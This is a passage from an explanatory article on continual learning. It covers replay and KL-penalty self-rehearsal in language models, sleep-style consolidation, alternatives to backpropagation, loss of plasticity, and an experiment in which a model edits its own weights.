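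The evidence that replay happens comes mostly from rodents. Some hippocampal neurons fire when the animal is at a particular place. While it rests or sleeps, they fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. When researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry this replay, rats consolidated their memories significantly worse, which is evidence that replay contributes to consolidation.

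Replay favours routes that led to rewards, and sometimes joins pieces of different routes into one the animal never took. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus reweights experience in this way, so that rare but important events influence the neocortex more than their frequency alone would allow. They leave open which old memories get mixed in with the new ones. The neocortex may supply the old material itself, through activity that reflects what it has already learned.

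### From buffers to generated memories

Engineers started using replay before complementary learning systems theory existed. Long-Ji Lin described replay for reinforcement learning agents in 1992. Biology did influence its best-known use, in the DeepMind program that learned Atari games. R&D World quotes Kumaran, who works at DeepMind, as saying that the theory inspired parts of the network. The program stored recent play in a buffer and mixed it into later training, which kept long runs of similar moments from dominating what the network learned.

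A buffer needs storage, and the old data may be private or no longer available. In 2017 Hanul Shin and colleagues trained a second network to imitate old examples, an approach known as generative replay, but it struggled with complicated images. In 2020 Gido van de Ven and two colleagues borrowed more from the brain. Their network used its own feedback connections, rather than a separate generator, to recreate activity in its hidden layers, much as the hippocampus reactivates patterns in the cortex and not in the eye. A context signal controlled which units took part. Without storing any data, the network achieved the best results of its time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, when it learned the categories one group at a time.

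In 2022, Timothy Tadros and colleagues tested a method closer to biology. After a network had learned a new task and lost the ability to do an old one, they gave it a sleep phase in which it received only noise and changed its weights by a Hebbian rule, with no error signal and no old examples. Activity related to the old tasks reappeared, and the network recovered much of the lost performance, so the old skill must still have been present in the weights in some form. But the experiments used small networks for recognising images.

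### A language model that rehearses its own text

Generative replay is easier with a language model, because the model is already a generator. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use the model's own text in place of stored data. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before the new training, sample text from it, and minimise

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

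L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, which is low when the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on the sampled text have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets how strongly that change is penalised. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights, whereas this method allows any change to the weights that leaves these predictions the same.

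The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the model's predictions from those of the frozen copy. Suppose that at some point in a text the frozen copy gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. If training shifts these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If nothing shifts, it is zero. A simpler method is to train on the sampled text as though it were ordinary data. On average this method pushes the weights in the same direction, but it gives a noisier signal because it treats whichever word the copy sampled as the only right answer.

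Marek and colleagues first trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time a new one began, but with self-generated replay the model forgot nothing. In both cases, every problem began with the name of its task, which removed any need to infer the task but did not prevent forgetting under ordinary training.

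Next they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general educational text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, the model learned less and forgot more, presumably because the added weights stay active on all text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked as well with text generated by the model as with the real pretraining data.

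The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's one-billion-parameter chat model. Chat models learn to answer prompts, not write them, so it isn't obvious how to get a representative sample of their knowledge. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a document in pretraining. It produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

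The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, both with the model's own text and with pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. Training on the OLMo text as ordinary data caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because that text was new to Llama and gave it more to learn. The KL penalty uses the text only to check that the model's predictions have not changed, so the source of the text matters less.

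Replay also reduced the computation needed for learning. A low learning rate reduces forgetting without replay, but a model that takes steps a tenth of the size needs about ten times as many. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train with large steps, and the model still kept its old knowledge.

### When the network is full

Replay fails in the two-weight network that sorted coloured shapes. If the size task's loss is multiplied by λ and added to the colour task's loss, the best setting is *w₁* = λ/(1 + λ) and *w₂* = 1/(1 + λ). When λ is above 1, the network keeps the size rule and never learns the colour rule. When λ is below 1, it learns the colour rule and loses the size rule. Replay preserves the old examples perfectly here, but no value of λ lets the network follow both rules.

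Marek and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models with little spare capacity. They pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for saving computing power, improved its Spanish without losing English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not do both. With a weak penalty, it learned the Spanish but forgot much of its English, and with a strong one it kept its English but never reached the target for Spanish.

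Language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model of this size can hold at most 3 megabytes. It had trained on 100 billion tokens, or hundreds of gigabytes of text, and had long since filled that capacity. Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss and found that larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, although replay made more difference than size.

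This limit could matter in practice, because companies train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. But apart from the Verilog test, the models tested were far smaller than those in commercial use, and most experiments added just one new task. Nobody measured the stored information directly, so the case for capacity relies on model size and training length as proxies for it.

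### What is left of the biology

This method uses little of complementary learning systems theory. It has no fast store, since the new examples are kept in an ordinary file and the model learns them directly. It has no rest period, and replay happens in the same training steps as new learning. Backpropagation makes all the changes, and each step also checks the new network against a complete frozen copy of the old one, which a brain has no obvious way to keep.

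Rehearsal remains, as does the suggestion by Kumaran and colleagues that a learner could generate the old material from its own knowledge. Computer modellers also had that idea by 1995, when Anthony Robins fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into later training. He called the method pseudorehearsal. Marek and colleagues can justify their version without appealing to the brain, since a model whose outputs on old text stay the same should do old tasks as well as before.

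Replay from a model's own samples lacks the selectivity of biological replay, and that selectivity might be worth adding. The samples mostly repeat what the model already produces often. A fact that appears in one of every billion samples gets almost no direct protection from being forgotten, and multiple-choice tests of general knowledge would not detect its loss.

Engineers can choose what a model replays to suit their own goals. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose old examples that should help with a new task. They calculate the direction in which each task's data would first push the weights, then replay more from past tasks whose direction matches the new task's. In their most favourable case, an arithmetic task with ten examples, adding well-matched old examples raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, about as much as doubling the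 number of new examples. Replaying all past tasks equally gave less than half that gain. Badly matched examples made learning worse on some tasks.

Meng and colleagues also tested what a frozen earlier copy of the model contributes, and found that it mainly keeps the model from drifting. The choice of copy mattered little, and attempts to make it pass on useful knowledge for the new task hurt performance on both the new task and the old ones. This supports the view that the KL penalty limits how much the model changes without teaching it anything.

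### A sleep phase for language models

A Google team has borrowed much more vocabulary from sleep. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) divide a model's life into waking and sleeping instead of the usual training and use. Google Research presents the design in a blog post, *The sleep framework* (October 2026), as a way for models to keep absorbing new facts after release.

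While the model is awake, it takes in new text. Its memory is a chain of blocks that update at different rates, for instance every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, so recent material sits in the fast blocks and older material in the slow ones. Sleep begins when a fast block is about to overwrite its contents, and it has two stages. In the consolidation stage:

1. The computer works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it.
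2. It switches on a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, until the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights.

The model generates its own training text. The new weights learn to match the old version's word probabilities, and reinforcement learning also rewards the model for finishing the old version's texts in a similar way. Behrouz and colleagues compare this stage to deep sleep, when the hippocampus passes memories to the neocortex.

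The other stage, dreaming, corresponds to REM sleep. The model writes practice material about what it has recently read. A temporary copy of the model trains on each piece, and the model receives a reward if the copy then does better on a test. This stage builds on SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model learns to write its own training data.

In one test of continual learning, models had to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining, after studying both in turn. A model that relied on its context alone mostly lost what it had learned. A version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it had learned each language separately. The sleep system also beat elastic weight consolidation at classifying text into categories that were introduced over time. Adding consolidation stages improved performance, while updating the slowest block more often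 reduced it. The latter result fits well with complementary learning systems theory, according to which lasting knowledge needs a slow learner.

Behrouz and colleagues tested factual learning by having a model study a passage and then answer questions without seeing it. The untrained model got 31.9% right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 33.4%. SEAL, which trains the model on material it writes itself but has no sleep phase, reached 46.7%. The full sleep system reached 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming, its own form of practice on self-written material. Most of the gain therefore came from that practice, which SEAL provides without sleep. With 200 passages, the sleep system's lead over SEAL was slightly larger, 46.2% against 43.2%. The sleep system also solved 80% of a set of abstract puzzles against SEAL's 72.5%, but that set had only eight test tasks.

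The best comparison with ordinary methods uses competition mathematics and a model with 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation here is an existing method in which a copy of the model that can see a worked solution teaches the same model without it. Scores are percentages averaged over 16 attempts:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
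| Self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Self-distillation with new weights | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 |
| Sleep without the imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| Sleep without new weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Full consolidation stage | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

The full method beats ordinary self-distillation by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so even the largest gap is less than one problem. Without the imitation reward, which has nothing to do with sleep, the method does about as well as self-distillation. New weights add about a point, but a mathematics test is a poor measure of their value, because they are meant to stop new knowledge from overwriting old. Marek's results give a better reason to expect new weights to help, since a model that gains capacity as it learns should not run out.

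None of these comparisons tests the central claim that a model needs a separate sleep phase. To support that claim, the team would have to show that the same consolidation and dreaming work less well when run continuously alongside new learning, with the same total compute. Brains may need to go offline because they use the same neurons to act and to rehearse, but a company can train one copy of a model while other copies serve its customers.

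### Do distorted dreams help?

In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that the strangeness of dreams is useful. A brain that learned only from its own limited, repetitive experience might overfit, learning the details too closely and handling new situations badly. The distorted replay in dreams would act like the noise that engineers add to training data to prevent the same problem.

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested this on an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's weights never changed. It kept its memories as text and rewrote them each night from a transcript of the day's conversations. Over ten simulated days, Zou corrupted 5% to 40% of the turns in each transcript before the rewrite, in some runs by replacing details with plausible wrong ones and in others by inserting passages from *Moby-Dick*.

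Neither kind of corruption helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks in any of 30 runs. With clean transcripts, it answered 76% of questions about past conversations correctly. Wrong details in 40% of turns cut this to 60%, and the agent often accepted the wrong version even when another turn had the right one. The *Moby-Dick* passages did no consistent harm, because the model identified them as out of place and left them out. In one run, its memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted.

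This is weak evidence against Hoel's theory, as Zou recognises. The theory is about a learner that gets its knowledge from its own daily experience, and this one had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Results also varied widely between the three conversation histories, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The Google system uses a milder form of distortion, adding a randomly chosen, irrelevant group of weights to each dream. Removing that feature lowered performance by 0.9 points with one passage and 1.5 with 200.

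### Large models that have already learned a lot

Researchers developed most methods against forgetting on small networks trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests whether the lessons apply to large models that control robots. These models start from a network pretrained on images and text, and usually train on many robot demonstrations as well. The researchers taught two of them, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, sequences of ten simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They compared these models, which have about 3 billion parameters each, with small models of 15 to 26 million.

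The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop in success on a task after the model had gone on to later ones. When the models replayed about 20% of the old data, the two large models, Pi0 and GR00T, gained 2 percentage points and lost 3 on old tasks, respectively. The small models lost between 13 and 25. With only 2% of the old data, the large models lost 12 and 18 points, and the small ones 46 to 52. The researchers describe forgetting at this level of replay as often zero. Their averages do not support that, but the large models forgot much less than the small ones.

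Pretraining did not remove the need for replay. On a sequence of tasks with different objects, Pi0 lost 70 points without replay and GR00T lost 75. Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped, with losses of 61 and 77 points. Replaying 20% of the data brought both models' losses close to zero.

The large and small models differed in several ways, because GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen while the small models trained nearly everything. A cleaner test used Pi0's design throughout. The version trained from scratch with 20% replay also forgot almost nothing, but it succeeded on only 66% of tasks when it first learned them, compared with 86% to 90% for the pretrained versions. A model can therefore show low forgetting because it learned less in the first place. Among versions trained from scratch, the larger ones forgot less, so size seems to help separately from pretraining.

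Pretrained models also recover quickly. After Pi0 had lost much of a task, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had needed the first time. A small model needed 33% to 187%. Much of the knowledge that Pi0 seemed to have forgotten was still in its weights but had become inaccessible, much like in the networks whose performance Tadros and colleagues restored with noise.

Language models show a similar but less consistent effect of size. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned models on eight varied tasks one after another, with 50 examples each and no replay, a model with half a billion parameters lost 13.4 points on earlier tasks and one with 7 billion lost 7.6. On eight tasks that all involved numerical reasoning, both lost 3.7 points.

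Experiments on small untrained networks therefore exaggerate how much special machinery a general model needs. They correctly show that learning new tasks in sequence without any rehearsal causes severe forgetting, but they also suggest that replay must be extensive or combined with other mechanisms, when a large pretrained model can manage with a modest amount. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues updated their theory of the brain partly because the neocortex turned out to learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. A pretrained robot model that learns to put a bowl on a stove already has representations of bowls and stoves, so it has less to change.

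As Marek's overtrained models showed, though, more pretraining helps only while there is room.

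## Learning rules: backpropagation and its biological rivals

Most methods for reducing forgetting add a penalty, silence some units or mix in old examples, but still use backpropagation to work out how each weight should change. Brains almost certainly do not run backpropagation in the form engineers use, so animals may keep learning without losing old skills partly because their neurons follow a better rule. Researchers have proposed several candidates for this rule and tested some of them on problems that ordinary networks struggle with.

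### Backpropagation by hand

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, use an example small enough to work through. A bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. A network models the bear with an input unit for the sight of the river, a hidden unit, and two output units for sound and smell. Weight *w* links the input to the hidden unit, and *v₁* and *v₂* link the hidden unit to sound and smell. All three weights start at 1 and the input is 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

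1. **Forward pass.** The hidden activity is *h* = *w* × 1 = 1, and the two predictions are *v₁h* = 1 and *v₂h* = 1.
2. **Output errors.** The target minus the prediction is −1 for sound and 0 for smell.
3. **Backward pass.** The hidden unit's error is *v₁* × (−1) + *v₂* × 0 = −1, so each output error travels back through the weight that helped to cause it.
4. **Update.** Each weight changes by the step size, times the error of the unit it feeds, times the activity of the unit it comes from. With a step size of 0.2, *w* and *v₁* fall to 0.8 and *v₂* stays at 1.

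In a deeper network, the backward pass repeats the calculation layer by layer, and one pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Without it, the computer would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the network each time.

After this update, the network's prediction for sound improves to 0.64, but its prediction for smell, which had been correct, is now 0.8. This happened because backpropagation changed *w* to correct the sound, and the smell prediction also depends on *w*. The smell prediction falls to about 0.76 on the next step and then recovers.

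### Why a brain probably cannot do this

The backward pass uses *v₁* and *v₂* in reverse. A synapse carries its signal one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running back, with strengths that exactly match the forward ones even as those change. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. The second problem is timing, because the update needs the hidden activity from the forward pass after the error has come back, so neurons would have to store that activity during a separate learning phase. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) adds a third, the reliance on a global error signal that passes backwards through the whole network.

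Francis Crick argued in 1989 against the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* rejects the resulting belief that the two are fundamentally incompatible, and points to longstanding proposals for how neurons could propagate errors. One came from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at DeepMind and two British universities. They suggested that feedback connections could shift the activity of neurons, and that local differences in activity could then serve as the error signal (Synced, 2020). *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* develops this into a model circuit that learns continuously, with no separate phase. The objections therefore rule out a literal copy of the algorithm in the brain, but not an approximation to it.

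Engineers also object to the backward pass because each layer has to wait for all the layers after it. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists possible benefits of rules that need only local signals: layers could learn in parallel, less information would move between them, and some kinds of hardware might use less energy.

### Learning without an exact backward pass

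**Feedback alignment**, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the backward copies of the forward weights with fixed random weights. The errors sent to the hidden units become useful because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. Suppose a chain has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with an input of 1 and a target of 1. The input-to-hidden weight *w* starts at 0, the hidden-to-output weight *v* starts at −0.5, and the feedback weight is fixed at +1. Because *v* is negative, the hidden unit's activity should fall, but the feedback raises it. With a step size of 0.2, the output moves the wrong way for three steps, down to −0.23. As the hidden unit becomes active, however, the ordinary update to *v* pushes it upwards. After five steps *v* is positive, matching the sign of the feedback weight, and after eight the output is 0.83. A variant, direct feedback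 alignment, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix for each, so the layers don't have to receive it in sequence.

**Equilibrium propagation** uses a network whose connections are equally strong in both directions and whose activity settles into a state of low "energy", a number the model defines.

1. Fix the input and let the activity settle.
2. Nudge the outputs slightly towards the target and let the activity settle again.
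3. Change each weight in proportion to (*x′y′* − *xy*)/β, where *x* and *y* are the activities at its two ends before the nudge, *x′* and *y′* are the activities after it, and β is the strength of the nudge.

If the product of two connected units' activities rises from 0.20 to 0.21 under a nudge of 0.1, the weight between them grows by 0.1 times the step size. As the nudge shrinks towards zero, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. The rule uses only the activity at each connection, but it still requires two phases and matching weights in both directions.

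**Predictive coding** gives each unit a prediction from the layer before and a companion neuron that signals the error in that prediction. For the bear, the energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½(*h* − *w*)² + ½(0 − *v₁h*)² + ½(1 − *v₂h*)²

Learning fixes the input, sets both outputs to their correct values, lets *h* settle where E is lowest, and only then changes the weights. Here *h* settles at ⅔, leaving errors of −⅓ at the hidden unit, −⅔ for sound and +⅓ for smell. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error at one end times the activity at the other, which is a Hebbian rule. The weight *w* falls to about 0.93 and *v₁* to about 0.91, while *v₂* rises to about 1.04, which compensates for the fall in *w*. The next predictions are 0.85 for sound and 0.97 for smell.

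Song and colleagues call this order of events **prospective configuration**, because the activity first moves to roughly what it should be after learning. Earlier researchers had also used settling, but they kept it very small or very brief so that the result would match backpropagation, as equilibrium propagation does with its tiny nudge. Song and colleagues did not limit it, and they argue that the resulting difference from backpropagation is an advantage.

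The bear's sound prediction moved less in one step with settling than with backpropagation, so it is fairer to compare how much the smell prediction fell for each unit drop in the sound prediction. It fell by 0.56 with backpropagation and 0.17 with settling. In simulations of randomly generated networks, Song and colleagues found that backpropagation interfered more with correct outputs as networks got deeper, while settling kept the interference much lower.

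Their networks do not fully avoid weight transport, because the settling step also uses *v₁* and *v₂* in reverse. Song and colleagues reply that if the forward and backward weights start equal, they receive identical changes and stay equal, and that gradual weight decay would remove any initial difference. Settling is also slow, typically taking about 60 steps per weight update.

### How far the rivals scale

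In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and versions of another rule, target propagation, on increasingly difficult image classification tasks. The rules did reasonably well on handwritten digits but did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

The gap has since narrowed. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) combines a local Hebbian rule with a global signal that guides the direction of change. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, trace the weakness of direct feedback alignment to its fixed matrices, which treat everything between a hidden layer and the output as if it were linear. They give each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the final answer from that layer's activity. The slope of the helper's prediction then converts the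 output error into an error for the layer. These are the percentages of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly:

| Rule | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb, an earlier Hebbian rule | small convolutional | 26.1 | 58.8 | 32.8 |
| Hebbian with global signal | ResNet-18 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 3.8 |
| Hebbian with global signal | VGG-16 | 65.6 | 71.5 | 5.9 |
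| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 25.0 |
| With helper networks | ResNet-32 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 7.9 |
| Direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 0.7 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| With helper networks | ViT-Tiny | 66.3 | 73.6 | 7.3 |

Both methods got closer to backpropagation by becoming less local. The Hebbian rule gained a global signal. Lin and colleagues divided each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary gradients inside each, and their helpers also learn by gradient descent. When they divided ResNet-32 into 16 modules, the strictest version, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 50.5%. It was 55.4% with four modules and 68.0% with backpropagation. They estimate that, in return, the backward computation on ResNet-32 takes less than a quarter of the time it takes with backpropagation.

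Learning rules closer to biology work on smaller problems. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) trains networks in which, as in biology, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Its five-layer convolutional network, trained with a local Hebbian rule, reached 42.3% accuracy on the 200-category Tiny ImageNet, well ahead of an earlier biologically motivated method.

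These networks are small by current standards. In their usual forms, ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights and VGG-16 about 138 million, while large language models have many billions. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) conclude that the largest demonstrated training runs still rely on backpropagation and its close relatives. They partly blame hardware, because today's chips are best at large, dense blocks of arithmetic and handle scattered local updates poorly. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap would remain on chips designed for local rules.

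### Resembling a brain and learning flexibly

Researchers often defend these rules by showing that they match biological data, but this doesn't show that they learn more flexibly. Song and colleagues have evidence for both claims.

A small network whose activity settles before its weights change reproduces a result from an experiment on human movement. People moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later they met the "blue" push on a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time they saw blue. In the network, feedback partly activates the hidden unit for "blue", so the weights from that unit change. Under backpropagation, that unit stays inactive because no blue is on the screen, so its weights do not change. The settling network also reproduces brain-scan results from a gambling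 task in which people who lost on one option raised their estimate of the other.

Similarity to brain activity is weak evidence about learning ability. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compares four learning rules with human scans and finds that a network with random weights can match the first visual area of the cortex (V1) better than one trained by backpropagation. Recurrent networks that Lin and colleagues trained with their method resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex more closely than networks trained by backpropagation through time did, but the method scored lower than backpropagation on ImageNet.

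In the test more relevant to flexibility, a network alternated between two tasks every four weight updates. It sorted clothing pictures into five categories in the first task, and pictures from five other categories in the second, using the same five output units for both. The network forgot less and relearned faster when it settled before learning than when it used backpropagation, with each rule at its best learning rate.

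This supports Song and colleagues' claim for small networks learning quickly, but the run lasted only 84 updates, or about 2,700 images at their default of 32 per update. A network that trains on one task for weeks faces a much harsher problem. Each hidden layer had only 32 units because, Song and colleagues explain, larger networks exceed 95% on these pictures under any of the rules, which makes the rules impossible to compare. They compared their rule with plain backpropagation, without replay or a consolidation penalty. They expect that brains also protect earlier memories by other mechanisms, so they do not present settling as a full answer to forgetting.

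Predictive coding had a particularly large advantage over backpropagation when researchers shuffled the meanings of five of the ten output units every 64 passes through the data. It also outperformed backpropagation on colour photographs with a convolutional network. In that test, though, both rules updated the weights 16 times on each batch of images, to suit predictive coding, whereas engineers using backpropagation normally update them once.

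### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton helped popularize backpropagation, then spent years looking for a learning method more like the cortex's. According to Synced (2022), he proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022 as a better account of how the cortex learns. It replaces backpropagation's backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise a score called "goodness" on real data and lower it on fake data.

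By 2023 Hinton suspected that the brain's learning algorithm might be worse than that of deep networks. Universities Canada's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a profile from his time at Google, quotes him calling the brain's algorithm "possibly not as good." In interviews in 2023, he argued that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a brain, yet stored far more facts than any person. He inferred that their learning algorithm must be better at fitting knowledge into connections.

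That argument is reasonable as far as it concerns storage. But a person who lives 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience for 100 trillion synapses, or some 40,000 synapses for every second. A brain has many connections for the data it receives, while a language model has few. Backpropagation could therefore be better for compressing large amounts of text and worse for learning from a single experience. Hinton has since talked more about where AI is heading. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (June 2026) reported his prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, which does not depend on whether machines learn the way brains do.

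### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, even when forgetting old ones doesn't matter. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it by training networks on a sequence of thousands of small ImageNet tasks, each requiring them to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores would mean the networks were learning less well. With 1,200 training images per task, networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

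In another test, a network learned the categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on the old ones. It was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch for the first 40 categories, but 5% less accurate once it had learned all 100. A simulated ant that learned to walk by trial and error improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its environment never changed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

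One cause of the loss of plasticity is dead units. If training drives the total input of a max(0, input) unit below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero and gradient descent cannot make it active again. Amii, the Alberta research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that as many as 90% of a network's units may die this way. Units can also become nearly identical. Some standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

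Dohare and colleagues' repair, continual backpropagation, trains in the ordinary way and occasionally replaces a unit:

1. After each update, recalculate every hidden unit's usefulness as 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
2. Ignore units younger than a set age, for instance 1,000 updates, because a new unit has had no time to become useful.
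3. Among the rest, pick the least useful unit and give it fresh random incoming weights, as at the start of training.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's answers stay the same until the unit learns something.

The method rarely replaces units. In the CIFAR-100 test it replaced one in 100,000 eligible units per update, or about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity completely. On the ImageNet tasks the method did best of all those tested, but an ordinary penalty on large weights also let networks keep improving over 5,000 tasks. The ant needed both replacement and the penalty. Dohare and colleagues compare their method to variation and selection in evolution, but no part of it imitates a neuron, and backpropagation still makes the useful changes.

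Later work extends the finding to language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting their word tables, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights got worse after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% at first but eventually got worse too.

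Larger models can train longer before their learning starts to suffer. That length of training grows with model size raised to the power 0.83, so a model twice as large can train about 1.8 times as long. Extrapolating, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect the effect to appear after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. The three smallest sizes they tried also lost plasticity on a steady mixture of all eight languages. The cause remains unclear. In one model, over 95% of the units in a single layer went nearly silent, but neither silent units nor large weights explained the decline in every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not try it.

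### Is forgetting curable this way?

Richard Sutton, author of *The Bitter Lesson* and a co-author of the plasticity study, now wants to build on that study's ideas. Constantin (2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*) reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. His new company, Oak Lab, is a joint venture with his former student Khurram Javed. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations for as long as it runs. According to the podcast's summary, Sutton regards catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

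The published experiments do not establish that replacing units prevents forgetting. Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting, and their CIFAR-100 test kept the old categories in the training data, so replay prevented forgetting. The procedure spares useful units from replacement, but gradient descent can still overwrite them. Replacing units would not have preserved the size rule in the two-weight network that lost it while learning colour.

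The idea could extend further, because a score that identifies useless units also identifies the ones worth protecting. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, another co-author of the plasticity study, have built a method that makes smaller changes to useful weights and adds noise to the others. Protecting useful weights resembles consolidation, which struggles when the system isn't told which task it is doing, so Sutton's claim depends on whether better measures of usefulness can overcome that problem.

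### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026 a language model improved its own weights without any of these rules. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights through a Python session that blocked gradients and optimisers. The model could see how it had failed on practice mathematics problems, read its own internal activity, write new values into its weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. Before the model submitted an edit, the system checked it once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use.

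In five of the first eight sessions run this way, the model withdrew its edit. The best edit from the other three raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. That edit increased one timing parameter by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In one example, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the model finish reasoning it could already do.

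This rule is neither backpropagation nor biological. It sends no error signal backwards, and its changes are not local. The model reasons about whole matrices and writes a short program to alter them, whereas a synapse has no comparable access to the rest of the brain. The ability also depended on model size. Under the same conditions, the 2-billion-weight version made no edit, the 4-billion version damaged itself and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

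Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of a copy of the model with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix by looking for extreme values, then capped them, which restored the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. So far the method has corrected faults, but every session started again from the original weights, and none tested whether a model could add a new skill by editing itself and keep the old ones.

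## Architectures modelled on the brain

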